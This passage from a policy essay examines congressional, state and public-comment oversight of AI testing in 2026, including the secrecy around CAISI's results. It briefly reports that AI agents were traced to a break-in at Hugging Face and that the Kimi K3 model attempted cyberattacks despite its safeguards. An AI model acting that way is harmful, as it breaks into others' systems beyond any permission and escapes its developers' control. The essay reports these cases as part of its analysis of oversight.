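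On 3 August, five Democratic senators put nine questions to the administration in their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). They asked what standards officials used to restrict a model, which agencies made the decision, what part CAISI played, and how a company could appeal. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days. Two days later, Republican Senator Jim Banks wrote to the Treasury secretary about oversight of unreleased models (*Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026).

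Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked most directly about the silence. In a letter of 13 August, he gave Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, until 1 September to justify the departure of two directors, the removal of documents about testing agreements and the block on CAISI's reports.

Khanna's letter also mentions an exception to the silence. In July, CAISI and UK AISI released a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. A report on a foreign product was easier for the White House to welcome than one about an American model. But the president's AI plan had also requested tests of Chinese models for propaganda and censorship, and Khanna complained that CAISI had stopped publishing them, which a wish to embarrass China cannot explain.

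Neither Khanna nor the five senators seem to have received a public answer. Gold (2026) reports in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that two Democratic senators were still asking on 6 October about the unpublished testing framework and the industry's influence on it.

An official can ignore a letter from the minority party with little consequence. The majority runs the committees and can issue subpoenas, which are legally enforceable demands for documents or testimony. Republicans held the majority in August, and Democrats will hold it from January. This change may be the election's most important effect on AI oversight, even if few people voted with CAISSI in mind.

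### Money, hearings and bills the president needs

FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that a bipartisan bill would establish CAISI in law and double its yearly funding from Congress to $20 million. The bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought the centre needed closer to $100 million. He proposed that amount in committee but withdrew the proposal because nobody yet knew what the centre would require. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also told the House in July that CAISI could use more money.

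More money would buy more tests, but voters would learn nothing from them if the White House kept the results secret. Congress could require the centre to publish its findings, except for details that would help an attacker. Wiblin suggests putting the centre's funding into a bill that the president can hardly refuse to sign, such as the annual defence bill. In December leaders of both parties wanted to use that bill to tighten limits on selling AI chips to China, partly in response to a scandal over Nvidia's dealings there, which had prompted Congress to respond within weeks.

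Senators can also question nominees for senior posts, and committees can put company staff under oath about accidents and unpublished tests. These powers make Congress a second overseer of the agencies. In Cooper and Kovacic's model, a regulator who thinks 60 is the best policy chooses 26.7 when an overseer with power φ = 3 wants 10. If Congress is added, wanting 90 with φ = 0.5, she chooses 33. If Congress doubles its power, she chooses about 38. More hearings would help her resist the president, but the president can dismiss her and would still have more influence than a committee that can embarrass her.

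Hearings are an output, however, and committees have their own reasons to produce them. Senator Ed Markey promised so many subpoenas that the companies would have to "plant new forests" for the paper. Lau and colleagues relay a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a single AI panel to protect their own jurisdictions. If these leaders compete for attention, they may prefer questions about electricity bills, which voters understand, to questions about how CAISSI tests for dangers that nobody has yet seen.

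### What states can teach each other

Most of the useful studies of elections and regulators compared American states, and some states now have their own AI laws. Democrats gained six governorships in November and took full control of six more state governments, so other states may pass AI laws too.

Some AI policies suit this kind of comparison. If one state pauses data centres and its neighbour does not, researchers can follow electricity prices, jobs and water use on both sides of the border. States where prices are already rising are more likely to impose a pause, so researchers would have to allow for that.

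State laws on frontier models are harder to compare, because people in California and Texas use the same models. A developer that improves its safeguards to satisfy California will probably improve them everywhere, including in Texas, so comparing the two states would make it look as if California's law had done nothing. Cato objects to this spillover because it lets one state's legislature in effect make rules for the whole country.

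Researchers could still compare companies large enough to fall under a state law with slightly smaller ones. They could also check whether California's confidential incident reports include accidents that developers had not disclosed elsewhere, if the state lets them see enough of the reports. Congress may limit these opportunities. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is reportedly rewriting a federal AI bill so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal rules. States could then try stricter rules, but researchers could not study what happens in a state with no rules.

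### Evidence in public comments

People who have no vote on a rule can still send the agency evidence in public comments, but companies could also use comments to flood the agency with favourable research. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) counted the sources cited in each of 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI.

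In comments of equal length, universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as individual companies did. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as companies did. More than half of the commenters cited their own organisation's work at least once, and 38 of the 779 commenters accounted for 55 per cent of these self-citations. Those 38 included universities and civil society groups as well as companies. When companies cited themselves, 64 per cent of the citations were to papers that had not yet passed peer review.

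Tran and colleagues conclude that companies probably do not capture AI regulation through comments alone. But they counted citations and did not measure whether the evidence was good or whether it changed a rule. A company's most persuasive evidence may be an uncited test result from its own systems. Companies can also make their case in private meetings, and trade associations cite laws and government documents on their behalf. Tran and colleagues mention Love's study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

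People also can't comment on a policy they haven't seen. The White House kept its testing framework secret, so an outside expert who could have spotted a flaw in it never had the chance.

### Scores on the four conditions

The table below scores AI developers and their overseers on the four conditions of corrective feedback. "Partial" means a condition holds for some important errors, and "weak" means it seldom holds. The right-hand column covers federal agencies and the politicians above them.

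| Condition | AI developers | Their federal overseers |
|---|---|---|
| The error shows | Partial: customers notice bad code, but not a small chance of disaster | Weak: since June the centre has kept most of its test results secret |
| It shows soon | Partial: OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in to its agents within days | Weak: six months on, the public cannot tell whether shutting down Fable was a mistake |
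| It costs whoever made it | Partial: OpenAI lost weeks of training, but its reported revenue rose by half that quarter | Partial: the president's party lost Congress, with AI at most one reason among several |
| Those who persist are replaced | Weak: investors valued OpenAI 47 per cent higher after the break-in than in March | Weak: the centre lost two directors in four months, neither for a known error in testing |
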